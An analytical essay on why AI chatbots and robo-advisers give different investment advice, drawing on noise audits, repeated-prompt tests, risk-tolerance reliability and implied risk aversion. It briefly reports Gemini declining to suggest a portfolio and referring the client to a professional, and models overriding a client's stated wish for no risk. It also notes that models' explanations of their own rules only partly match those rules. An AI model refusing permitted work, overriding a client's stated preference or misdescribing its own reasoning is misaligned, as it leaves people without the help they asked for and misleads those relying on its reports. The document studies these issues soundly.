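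The first question was how much a family should keep in emergency savings. In *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), the client is a 30-year-old with a full-time job, an income of $100,000, an unemployed spouse, two children and a house without a mortgage. The models' recommendations ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, or about 2.3 to 4.5 months of the family's pre-tax income. Claude recommended the highest figure, regardless of the client's race or gender.

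In the second question, a similar 30-year-old with a low risk tolerance had $300,000 to invest for ten years. Gemini declined to suggest a portfolio and recommended a professional. White's *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* reports that the other six models put between 15 and 40 percent in stocks, or $45,000 to $120,000. The Bond University prompt told the models not to refuse, and Gemini's refusal here suggests that this instruction may have mattered a lot, although the two tests also used different versions of Gemini.

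The six chatbots' recommendations spanned 25 points, while robo-advisers' recommendations for Boreiko and Massarotti's conservative investor spanned the full 100. But six chatbots would tend to show a narrower range than 53 robo-advisers because there are fewer of them, and the investors differed in age, wealth and horizon. To find out whether chatbots or robo-advisers disagree more among themselves, researchers would need to give both the same client.

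The third question asked what share of their savings a retired 67-year-old should withdraw each year, and accounts of the answers conflict. Peat reports that all seven chatbots gave everyone the same answer, 4 percent, which is a common rule of thumb for making savings last. White reports that five recommended 4 percent and two recommended 5. Quartz reports that two chatbots recommended 5 percent for some demographic profiles and 4 percent for others. White's and Quartz's accounts are compatible if White describes only one version of the prompt, but Peat's contradicts both. The difference between 4 and 5 percent is $5,000 a year on savings of $500,000. In all three accounts, at least five of the seven chatbots recommended 4 percent, so this question had the least disagreement.

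Some chatbots changed their advice with the person's race or gender. DeepSeek recommended 75 percent in bonds for the household of an African American man and 30 percent for the households of a white man and a white woman, Quartz reports. Meta AI, by contrast, gave the African American man's household the most equities of the three. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency savings for women and African Americans than for white men, according to Peat. Chatterjee suggests a model might predict that a minority worker would take longer to find a new job and so need more savings.

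It is hard to know how much of this is chance. Neither the researchers' conference summary nor the press accounts mention asking any chatbot the same question twice. If they asked each question once, seven chatbots answered three questions for each of three households, giving 63 answers in all. DeepSeek's jump of 45 points in bonds is far larger than the 0.6 to 4.2 points by which Nandi's models changed their stock share when asked again. But Nandi tested different models a year later, and a free chatbot in 2025 may have been less consistent. The opposite results for DeepSeek and Meta AI could reflect two different biases or two unusual answers, and asking each question ten times would have largely settled which.

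### Rating a client's appetite for risk

Models could also disagree when they score a client's appetite for risk, before they choose a portfolio. Two studies of older models have looked at this separately.

Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie wrote ten descriptions of clients and asked bankers at a Swiss bank to rate each one on a risk scale from 1 to 5. They then had ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, rate each client 16 times. The University of Zurich's *Study* (2025), a summary of their work, reports no significant difference between the bankers and the chatbots in about half the cases, and says the differences in the others had little economic effect. The bankers' scores varied more than the chatbots'. However, the chatbots tended to apply general rules and miss details that set a client apart. Ten clients and two models give only a rough idea of how often models differ,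 and the summary compares the chatbots with the bankers, not with each other.

In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 1,720 client profiles. They wrote a formula that turns facts about a client into a score between −14 and 28. For example, a client gets 2 points for being under 30, loses 1 for having dependents and loses 2 if their debts exceed 40 percent of their assets. Country and gender don't affect the formula's score, so any effect they have on a model's score is a sign of bias. The researchers used the formula to sort the clients into three groups, then asked the models to score the same clients.

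These are the average scores, worked out from the gaps that the researchers report between each model and an ideal score for each group:

| Model | Low-risk clients | Medium-risk clients | High-risk clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | −5.0 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 11.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 14.2 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.3 | 12.9 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 12.5 | 21.2 |
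| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (405B) | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 (70B) | 3.9 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| Mistral small (24B) | 6.5 | 14.2 | 21.2 |

The models disagree most about cautious clients. Their average scores for this group are up to 5.7 points apart, compared with 3.1 for medium-risk clients and 2.0 for high-risk ones. The formula classes scores up to 5 as conservative and scores starting at 6 as moderate. GPT-4o mini and Mistral small therefore placed the average cautious client in the moderate group, where an adviser would normally recommend more equities.

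All eight models scored the cautious clients well above the ideal. The models may share an error, but the ideal is a single number near the middle of each group's range, and the formula involves choices, such as how many points to deduct for a child. The gaps between the models are easier to interpret because they do not depend on the formula being right.

Figures from Chawla and colleagues suggest that the choice of model matters more than the client's country or gender, though they stress bias by country and gender and conclude that the models violate financial and AI regulations. For cautious clients, changing the country moved a model's average score by at most 1.2 points. The gender differences often changed direction. In this group, GPT-4o mini scored American men 0.6 points above American women, but Australian women 0.5 points above Australian men. That looks more like chance than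 a consistent gender bias.

Two models from one provider can also differ more than models from different providers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI, differ by 5.4 points on cautious clients, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by only 1.2. Size may be part of the reason. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and found that larger models responded more to the facts about the client than smaller ones did. The scores fit this pattern, since the gap between the average low-risk client and the average high-risk client was 18.4 points for GPT-4o and only 14.3 for GPT-4o mini.

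## Is the disagreement random or a stable rule?

When two advisers give Nora different portfolios, each may be following a rule that would produce the same portfolio again tomorrow, or one of them may have given an answer it wouldn't repeat. We can't tell which from one answer each. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that noise shows up only in the statistics of many judgments.

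In a 2021 book, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in professional judgments. They recommend measuring it with a noise audit, which gives the same case to many people who do the same job. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an audit at an investment firm where analysts valued a company from identical accounts. The valuations of any two analysts differed by 44 percent on average. A cross-provider audit uses the same design with advisers instead of analysts, and neither kind of audit requires a correct answer.

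Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three parts. Level noise is a difference in averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another across all cases. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases, so a judge who is lenient overall may still be hard on thieves. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case on different days. In investment advice, one adviser may recommend more shares than another on average, two advisers may respond differently to the same clients, or one adviser may change its answer between runs. Level and pattern noise are part of the adviser's decision rule, the stable way in which it turns client profiles into recommendations, but variation between runs is not.

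"Noise" describes disagreement among the investment firm's analysts better than disagreement among competing advice providers. The firm wants its analysts to be interchangeable, but the providers never promised to be, and a stable difference between them could be an error or a defensible choice.

### Two advisers and two clients

Suppose an auditor asks adviser A and adviser B about two clients, twice each. These are the recommended equity shares, in percent:

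| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Adviser's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 58 and 62 | 38 and 42 | 50 |
| Adviser B | 79 and 81 | 29 and 31 | 55 |
| Client's average | 70 | 35 | 52.5 |

Adviser B recommends 20 points more than adviser A for client 1 and 10 points less for client 2. These differences partly cancel, leaving the advisers' averages only 5 points apart, so an auditor who compared only the averages would conclude that the two are much alike.

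To separate the parts, write each recommendation as

equity share = overall average + adviser + client + pattern + run.

The overall average is 52.5 percent. Adviser A's average is 2.5 points below it, and client 1's average is 17.5 points above it. If nothing else mattered, A would recommend 52.5 − 2.5 + 17.5 = 67.5 percent for client 1. A's two answers for client 1 average 60, so the pattern term, also called an interaction, is −7.5. The same calculation gives +7.5 for A with client 2, +7.5 for B with client 1 and −7.5 for B with client 2. The rest is variation between runs, which is 2 points either way for A and 1 point either way for B.

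Squaring each part and averaging over the eight answers gives its share of the variance:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Clients differ | 306.25 | 82.5% |
| Advisers differ on average | 6.25 | 1.7% |
| Advisers respond differently to clients | 56.25 | 15.2% |
| Answers differ between runs | 2.5 | 0.7% |

Both advisers recommend more shares for client 1, but B's recommendations for the clients differ by 50 points and A's by only 20. This difference in pattern accounts for nine times as much of the variation as the difference between the advisers' averages.

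If the auditor had asked each question only once, the calculated interaction would have been anywhere from 6 to 9 points, depending on which answers came up. The auditor could not have told how much of it reflected a stable pattern and how much was chance. The error is small in this example because the advisers are consistent. If their answers varied by 20 points between runs, chance alone could produce a large interaction between two advisers with identical rules.

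Real advisers have differed in both level and pattern. In the Bond University test, Claude's riskier portfolios were mostly a difference in level, while its opposite response to education savers was a difference in pattern. The robo-advisers' disagreement over whether BETTER FINANCE's millennial or baby boomer should hold more shares was also a difference in pattern, because a difference in averages can't reverse the order of two clients.

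### How much varies between runs

A robo-adviser with fixed rules has no occasion noise. If Nora gives the same answers again, she gets the same portfolio until the provider changes the rules. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms "will eliminate the noise" and the differences between people's judgments. That is true within a single algorithm, but differences in level and pattern remain when many providers each write their own.

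Language models reintroduce occasion noise, in amounts that depend on the model and the task. Most repeated answers in the Bond University test were identical, but those models only had to pick one of three portfolios. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), Cho, Bae and Kim had three models answer an investor questionnaire 100 times. Gemini's answers stayed the same, Llama's varied somewhat and GPT's varied most. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rumpf and colleagues that compared human advisers with a language model and found substantial randomness in the model's recommendations.

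*LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports tests of financial tasks with 16 runs per condition. Some models gave identical output every time, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was consistent in only 12.5 percent of runs. The small model Qwen2.5 7B was fully consistent at temperature 0. At temperature 0.2, its consistency fell to 56 percent when it answered questions from documents but stayed at 100 percent when it summarized text or wrote database queries. These rates count only identical output as consistent. Two replies can give the same recommendation in different words, so the rates understate how often the substance of the advice stays the same.

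Outside finance, researchers have compared this randomness with the differences between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models grade the same answers and repeated the grading ten times. The standard deviation between graders was two to four times that within a single grader. On one measure, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823, a gap that persisted across the material. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which also studied models as graders, found that stronger models gave more consistent answers when asked again, but large, stable differences in the graders' severity remained. If the same is true of financial advice, better models will vary less from one answer to the next but will still disagree with each other.

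In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, a study closer to investing, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models scored each call on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk, without repeat runs. On average, 34.4 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between calls, 33.4 percent from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2 percent from how particular models responded to particular calls.

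That last 32.2 percent mixes consistent patterns with chance, and the two can't be separated because each model scored each call only once for each measure. Some of it is probably consistent. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0. The two explanations suggest different definitions of political risk, but one example can't show how much of the 32.2 percent comes from such differences. Boustanifar and Mansouri set the temperature to 0, which reduces randomness but doesn't reliably remove it.

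### The same client on another day

A stable rule can still give the same client different advice at different times, because the client's answers vary. Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo point out in *One Size Fits None* (2026) that investors overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses. They warn that advice can match a client's stated preference and still be unsuitable.

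For its Survey of Consumer Finances, the US Federal Reserve asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Respondents chose one of four statements, from no risk at all to substantial risk for substantial returns. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41 percent chose a different statement in 2009, and 7.5 percent moved by two or more levels.

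Nandi and three co-researchers used these answers to test seven language models. They took 800 of the households and described each one twice, with the same age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. One description included the person's 2007 answer to the risk question, and the other included the 2009 answer. Each model then recommended a percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks. For the first 200 households, the researchers also sent every prompt twice to see how much the advice varied when the prompt stayed the same.

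| Model | Average change, all households | Average change where the answer differed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

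The average over all households is lower because most people gave the same answer twice. For those who didn't, the advice moved by 24 to 35 points. For one profile in the study, a 46-year-old with $37,000 in financial assets, a change of that size would shift about $9,000 to $13,000 into or out of stocks.

Randomness in the models' answers explains little of this. At temperature 0, the average change for the first 100 households was 12.1 to 17.6 points, compared with 11.8 to 18.2 at the default setting. Some providers may ignore the temperature setting for certain models, but the results from repeated prompts support the same conclusion. The researchers also reworded the prompt in three ways, for example by having the client write in the first person or by telling the model to act in the client's best interest. No rewording shifted a model's average change by more than 2.5 points.

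The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have become more cautious. Nandi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take financial risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points on the 0-to-10 scale, and the models' advice changed by 11.2 to 17.7 points on average.

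To trace the rules, the researchers described each of 100 other households eleven times, once for every rating from 0 to 10. The recommended stock share rose by 5.3 percentage points per rating point with Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 7.8 with Mistral Large 4, in nearly a straight line until it flattened near the top. Two clients with ratings of 3 and 7 would get stock shares about 21 points apart from Claude Haiku 5.5 and 31 points apart from Mistral Large 4. This is a difference in pattern, like the one between advisers A and B. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

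Younger clients get the least stable advice. In the main test, the average change across all seven models was 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also responded more strongly to those answers. At a rating of 10, the models recommended about 85 percent in stocks for clients under 40 but only 55 percent for the oldest group, so an older client's advice has less room to change. Poorer households also received less stable advice, but wealth had no detectable effect after controlling for age, income and education.

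### How much should the advice move?

These changes are large but not necessarily excessive. If the answer to the risk question carries information about the client's attitude to risk, the advice should change with it, by an amount that depends on how reliable the answer is.

Nandi and colleagues borrow a formula from classical test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with imperfect measurements. It treats the client's answer as the true attitude plus random error. An adviser can also guess the attitude from the client's other facts, such as age and wealth. The best estimate then combines the two:

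estimated attitude = prediction from facts + λ × (answer − prediction from facts).

The weight λ says how far to trust the part of the answer that the facts did not predict:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²).

Here ρ is the reliability of the answer, which the researchers take to be the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers, 0.47. R² is the share of the variation in answers that the client's facts predict, 0.21. So

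λ = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

If the variation in people's answers is divided into 100 units, a reliability of 0.47 means that 47 units reflect real attitudes and 53 are error. The facts already account for 21 of the 47. The answer therefore adds the other 79 units, 26 of attitude and 53 of error, so about a third of what it adds is attitude.

If the four statements are numbered from 1 to 4, and a client's facts predict a 2 but she answers 3, the formula puts her attitude at 2.33, a third of a level above the prediction. GPT-6.1 Sol changes its recommended stock share by 26.7 points for each level of the answer. If that is its full response to attitude, her answer should raise her recommended stock share by about 9 points.

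A model might already discount the answer, though, and then the formula would discount it twice. To check, the researchers told the models that answers to the question were very reliable. A model that had been applying the correct discount should then have responded about three times as strongly as before. Five of the seven hardly changed. Claude Haiku 5.5's response without the instruction was 89 percent as strong as its response with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77 percent as strong. The formula implies 33 percent. The researchers treated each model's response with the instruction as its full response to attitude, and calculated that the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should.

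This result rests on five assumptions. The error in the answer must be unrelated to both the client's true attitude and the other facts about the client. The advice must rise in a straight line with the answer, which is roughly true except at the top of the scale. The correlation between the two answers must measure reliability, which it understates if people changed their minds between 2007 and 2009. Finally, a model told that the answer is very reliable must show its full response to attitude, but it might instead ignore the instruction or respond to it by giving the answer extra weight.

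The assumption about reliability matters a lot, as the researchers found when they repeated the calculation with higher values:

| Reliability of the answer (ρ) | Weight on the answer (λ) | How many times too much the advice moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (estimated) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

At a reliability of 0.80, higher than the researchers have seen for any single question of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is statistically compatible with the benchmark, but the other six models still exceed it. The size of the swings is measured directly and doesn't depend on any of the assumptions. The swings are probably excessive, but this is a weaker claim because it depends on a theory of what the client's answer means. The benchmark also holds each model only to that model's own view of how attitude should affect advice,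 so a model that recommended far too many stocks to everyone could pass.

### Warning the model or asking the client

The researchers tried an obvious remedy, which was to warn the models that the answer is unreliable. They added a note saying that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. With the note, the change in advice shrank by 4.0 to 8.7 points on average for six of the models, but by only 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

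But with the note, the models also advised clients who had said they were not willing to take any financial risk to hold 22 percent in stocks on average, up from 4 percent. For the 46-year-old with $37,000, that is a rise from about $1,500 to about $8,100. For clients at the two highest risk levels, the models lowered the share in stocks by 6 to 8 percentage points. The formula would also have moderated extreme answers, but it would have moved them towards what each client's own facts predict, and it would have changed the average advice by only about 2 points. The models instead moved clients towards the same middle and gave more weight to age. For a client who really wants no risk, this overrides a stated preference, which raises an ethical question as well as a statistical one.

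More questions did not clearly help either. When the researchers gave the models each Basel or Berlin client's answers to three questions about specific investments, most models' advice changed less, but it also differed less between clients. Only Mistral Large 4 became clearly steadier relative to the differences between clients. The models also recommended 5.8 to 12.1 points less in stocks. A proper questionnaire might do better, since these questions dealt with particular products. In theory, averaging three equally good versions of the original risk question would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but the researchers did not test such a questionnaire.

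Asking the client worked much better. In a separate test with 200 households, Nandi and colleagues gave the models the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level higher or lower. A scripted adviser then asked which statement described the client's current attitude, and whether any difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version the client had misread the question and stood by the old answer, and in another the client had changed their mind.

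| | Unwanted change, when the old answer still holds | Response to a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| With the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| After the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The changes are larger than in the main test because every client's answer changed. The warning roughly halved both columns, since it gave the models no way to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. The question removed nearly all the unwanted change and kept the response to a real change. It worked almost as well when the researchers put the question and the reply into a single prompt, so the extra information seems to matter more than the conversation.

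These conditions are close to ideal, because the adviser always asked and the client always replied clearly. Real clients may not know whether they have changed their minds or only read the question differently, and a model left to itself may never ask. The test shows that the models can use a clear explanation, but not that they would get one from Nora.

### What an audit has to repeat

Before treating a difference between two language models as part of their rules, an auditor has to send each model the same prompt more than once, and how many times depends on the model. Two answers from Mistral Large 4 to the same prompt differed by 4.2 points on average. If its answers follow a bell curve, each has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. The gap between two models this variable, each asked once about the same client, would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.3 points,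 so a gap of 5 points is very weak evidence that their rules differ. With five answers from each model, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages falls to about 2.4 points. For two models as consistent as Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap of 5 points would be convincing after a single run.

Repeating one client's prompt doesn't show how the adviser treats other clients. To establish that an adviser is riskier on average, or more cautious with education savers, the auditor needs many clients, including many with the feature being tested. *CyclicJudge* found in one of its tests that adding distinct cases always made the results more precise. With a fixed budget, the auditor will usually learn more from a few repeats for each of several hundred clients than from fifty repeats for each of ten.

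The auditor should also reword the prompt and vary the client's answer to the risk question, as Nandi and colleagues did. If a gap disappears when the client writes in the first person, it depends on the phrasing. If it appears only when the client says "average risk", and not when the client gives the neighboring answer, it is real but much narrower than a general difference in caution.

Finally, the whole test needs to be repeated later. A robo-adviser may give the same answer every time today but a different one after its provider revises the model portfolios, and some services changed their advice to BETTER FINANCE's clients from year to year. Providers also replace their language models, often within months, and a rule measured in one version may not hold in the next.

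## When is a difference in advice a difference in values?

Suppose that every time the auditor asks, one adviser recommends that Nora hold 80 percent of her money in shares and another recommends 40 percent. Chance doesn't explain such a stable difference, but there are four other possible explanations. One is that the providers have different values, since the second may care more about protecting her from losses.

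One adviser may be making an error, such as misreading the client's profile, getting the arithmetic wrong or relying on a tax rule that doesn't exist. Recommending a different portfolio is not enough to count as an error because, as Ross and Lo point out in *One Size Fits None*, reasonable advisers will disagree about the right allocation and there is no agreed answer to check against. According to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), the financial technology firm Saturn put 121 financial questions to 18 popular models, five times each. The models got 57 percent wrong on average, and 88 percent of the harder ones. Errors can also be consistent. Software that mistakes Nora's 20-year horizon for a 2-year one will recommend too few shares every time.

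The advisers may make different factual assumptions, for instance about how much shares will earn or how secure Nora's job is. They may also hold different values, with one giving more weight to growth and the other to avoiding a bad outcome.

Advisers may also work under different constraints or conventions. Wealthfront's cap on US stocks is a constraint. So is a bank's instruction to discuss only its own funds, though that instruction may also serve the bank's interests. A convention is a habit that isn't tailored to the client. When Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who follow GPT-5.2's advice for life, 31 percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent, and more than 98 percent of the recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4 percent of savings, the familiar rule of thumb. An adviser with the same values but a different rule of thumb would give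 different advice.

### The same portfolio from different reasons

Economists have a standard formula for how much to hold in shares:

equity share = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

The expected excess return is how much more shares should earn each year than a safe investment. The variance is the square of the volatility. Risk aversion is a number that measures how strongly the client, or the adviser on the client's behalf, dislikes risk.

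The formula comes from giving each portfolio a score, which is its expected gain minus a penalty for risk:

score = share × excess return − ½ × risk aversion × share² × variance.

Each extra dollar in shares adds the same expected gain but a larger penalty than the last. The score is highest where the next dollar adds as much penalty as gain, which is where the excess return equals risk aversion × share × variance. Dividing both sides by risk aversion × variance gives the formula, share = excess return / (risk aversion × variance).

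Economists use the term "implied risk aversion" for the dislike of risk that would make a recommended portfolio the best one, given the assumed returns. If volatility is 18 percent (a variance of 0.0324) and the excess return is 5 percent, an equity share of 80 percent implies a risk aversion of 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.0324), or about 1.9. A share of 40 percent implies about 3.9. Someone with $100,000 who faces a coin toss to win or lose $10,000 would pay a little under $1,000 to avoid it if their risk aversion were 1.9, and about $1,900 if it were 3.9.

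On this reading, the second adviser dislikes risk on Nora's behalf twice as much as the first. But both advisers could have a risk aversion of 2.57 and disagree about the market instead:

| If the advisers differ only in | Adviser recommending 80% | Adviser recommending 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Expected excess return | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Expected volatility | 15.6% | 22.1% |

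Each row changes one input and holds the other two at their values from the set 2.57, 5 percent and 18 percent. All three rows produce the same advice, and so do countless combinations of these changes. An auditor can't work out the three inputs from one recommendation, because it gives only one equation with three unknowns.

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes the same problem with human choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining selfish or fair-minded preferences with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two selfish proposers who expect a low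 offer to be rejected.

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has correct expectations, so that they only have to infer preferences. Manski finds the assumption implausible, because ordinary people would have to solve the same statistical problems that economists still argue about. The assumption is no more plausible for advisers, since the robo-advisers BETTER FINANCE studied forecast very different growth for similar portfolios.

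Inferring values from advice can still be informative if the reader knows what the inference is based on. Choukhmane and colleagues looked for the preferences that would lead a rational planner to save and invest most like someone who follows a language model's advice from age 22 to 89. They estimated risk aversion together with patience, which is the weight given to next year's well-being relative to this year's. A patience of 1 means that both years count equally.

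| Model and type of prompt | Risk aversion | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompts by ordinary people | 5.3 | 1.034 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompts by ordinary people | 5.3 | 1.032 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompts by ordinary people | 5.1 | 1.054 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt by the researchers | 4.7 | 0.990 |

One model's seemingly extreme preference for the future depended heavily on how the client asked. Its patience of 1.034 looks like a strange value judgment because, compounded over 30 years, it makes well-being at the end of that period count 2.7 times as much as well-being today. With the researchers' prompt, the figure falls to 0.74 times. That prompt stated the expected returns, taxes and pension rules, but it also supplied full details of the client and asked for the advice of a professional trained in portfolio theory, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

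The estimates also depend on the economists' own model. For the average recommended equity share of about 65 percent, the simple formula above gives a risk aversion of 2.4. The economists' model, which counts future wages as well as savings and makes its own assumptions about returns, gives 5.3. No single risk aversion reproduces the advice to hold relatively few shares at 25 and more by 45, so part of the advice may be a convention, such as building an emergency fund first.

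### Giving every adviser the same forecast

The simplest way to rule out different forecasts as the cause is to give the models the expected returns. The Bond University researchers did this, listing each portfolio's expected return, volatility and largest past loss. The models still disagreed about more than a quarter of the clients, and only Claude took more risk for education savers than for retirement savers. Different forecasts are therefore unlikely to explain those disagreements, unless the models relied on their training instead of the figures in the prompt.

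When returns are stated, we can also work out what each choice implies about the client's risk aversion. With the score above and the Bond University figures, the 90 percent portfolio is best for a client whose risk aversion is below about 3.0, and the 30 percent portfolio is best above about 3.5. The 60 percent portfolio is best only between those two values, yet Claude recommended it to half of the clients, although about a third of them were conservative and a third aggressive. It seems unlikely that so many clients fell within such a narrow range. Claude was probably not using anything like this formula, and may have followed a convention that moderate clients should get the middle portfolio.

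An auditor can test whether an adviser follows the formula by changing the stated figures. If the forecast excess return falls from 5 to 3 percent, an adviser that follows the formula should cut an equity share of 80 percent to 48. If it still recommends 80, it isn't using the forecast, and calculating a risk aversion from its answer makes little sense. If its answers follow the formula across several forecasts, the auditor can calculate the risk aversion with much more confidence. The auditor would still need to establish other assumptions, including how safe the client's job is, what else she owns and how long she will live.

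### Asking the adviser to choose between gambles

An adviser doesn't need to forecast anything to evaluate a gamble with stated odds. The auditor might ask whether to take $400 for certain or a 50% chance of $1,000, and then vary the certain amount until the adviser changes its answer. Psychologists and economists have measured people's attitudes to risk this way for decades.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested whether such choices predict advice. They gave 54 language models gambles, survey questions about risk, and dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to retrain for a new career. They kept the 29 models that were capable and consistent enough to measure. Another model then compared the replies to each dilemma and judged which was riskier.

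The survey predicted how risky a model's advice was, but the gambles did not. This is odd, because respondents to the survey rate how likely they are to take up things like skydiving. Each extra point on its seven-point scale was associated with an increase of 5 percentage points in the chance that a model would recommend the riskier course. The pattern held loosely for five newer models the researchers tested afterwards. Models from Anthropic tended to look fairly bold in the survey and fairly cautious in the gambles, so an auditor who used only one test could easily rank the providers wrongly.

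Fish and colleagues found that many models treat a small gamble as a math problem and pick the option with the higher average payout. Differences between models appeared only when the stakes reached about $1,000. The survey's dilemmas weren't portfolio decisions, and nobody has yet shown that a model's answers would predict how much of a portfolio it would recommend putting in stocks.

The wording of a gamble also affects what models choose. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same risky choices to six somewhat older models in terms of either what would be saved or what would be lost. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often with the loss wording. The same model can therefore look cautious in one version of the test and reckless in the other.

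### Raising the stakes

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a certain sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50 percent more or 50 percent less than a set average. They raised that average from $10 to $10 million. At $10, GPT-5.6 Sol chose whichever option had the higher average payoff. At $10 million, it would give up about 8 percent of the average for certainty, compared with about 15 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to choosing by average payoff at every level.

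A model can become more cautious at higher stakes without its values changing. People with savings have little reason to worry about losing $5, so one fixed attitude to risk can make a model nearly indifferent to risk at $10 and cautious at $10 million. The results do show that an auditor who tests only small sums will miss most of the differences between models.

If the recipient has little other money, the $10 million figures imply a risk aversion of about 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.1 for Opus and Gemini, and 1.9 for Sonnet. The estimate from GPT-5.6 Terra's lifetime advice was 5.3. Terra and Sol are different models, and the gamble figures would be higher if we assumed that the recipient was already rich. But both models are from the same company and generation, so a gap this wide suggests that the gambles and the advice measure different things.

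Even a well-designed gamble can't distinguish a dislike of risk from a declining use for additional money. As Mikaelson and colleagues note, someone may take the sure sum because uncertainty bothers them or because they have no use for a fortune. For Nora's portfolio, the two reasons often lead to the same advice, but an adviser would need to discuss them with her differently.

An adviser's choice can also depend on whom it is choosing for. In another test by the same researchers, the gamble paid tokens in an imaginary game, and a model that considered only the average payout would switch to the sure payment at about 9.5 tokens. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person. Five of the nine models made some distinction of this kind. But the researchers had asked the models to estimate what the person would prefer. Kimi's caution may therefore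 reflect a factual belief about what people want, and be little evidence of how much risk it would otherwise consider right for them.

### Asking for the assumptions

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their expectations as probabilities. An auditor can do the same with advisers. If the first reports an expected excess return of 6.7 percent and the second reports 3.3 percent, the formula gives both a risk aversion of 2.57, and the apparent difference in values disappears.

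A robo-adviser's provider can look up the forecast that its software uses. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match the rule behind the recommendation. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of fictitious people, using randomly chosen weights for each feature of the options. The models never saw the weights written down. When the researchers later asked for them in a separate conversation, the weights the models reported correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

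Before the training, the models could not guess the weights, so the trained models had learned something about their own rules. But a correlation of 0.54 means their reports accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in the real weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls this correlation "faithfulness" and keeps it separate from whether the model learned the rule its trainers intended. How accurately an adviser describes its rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule is good.

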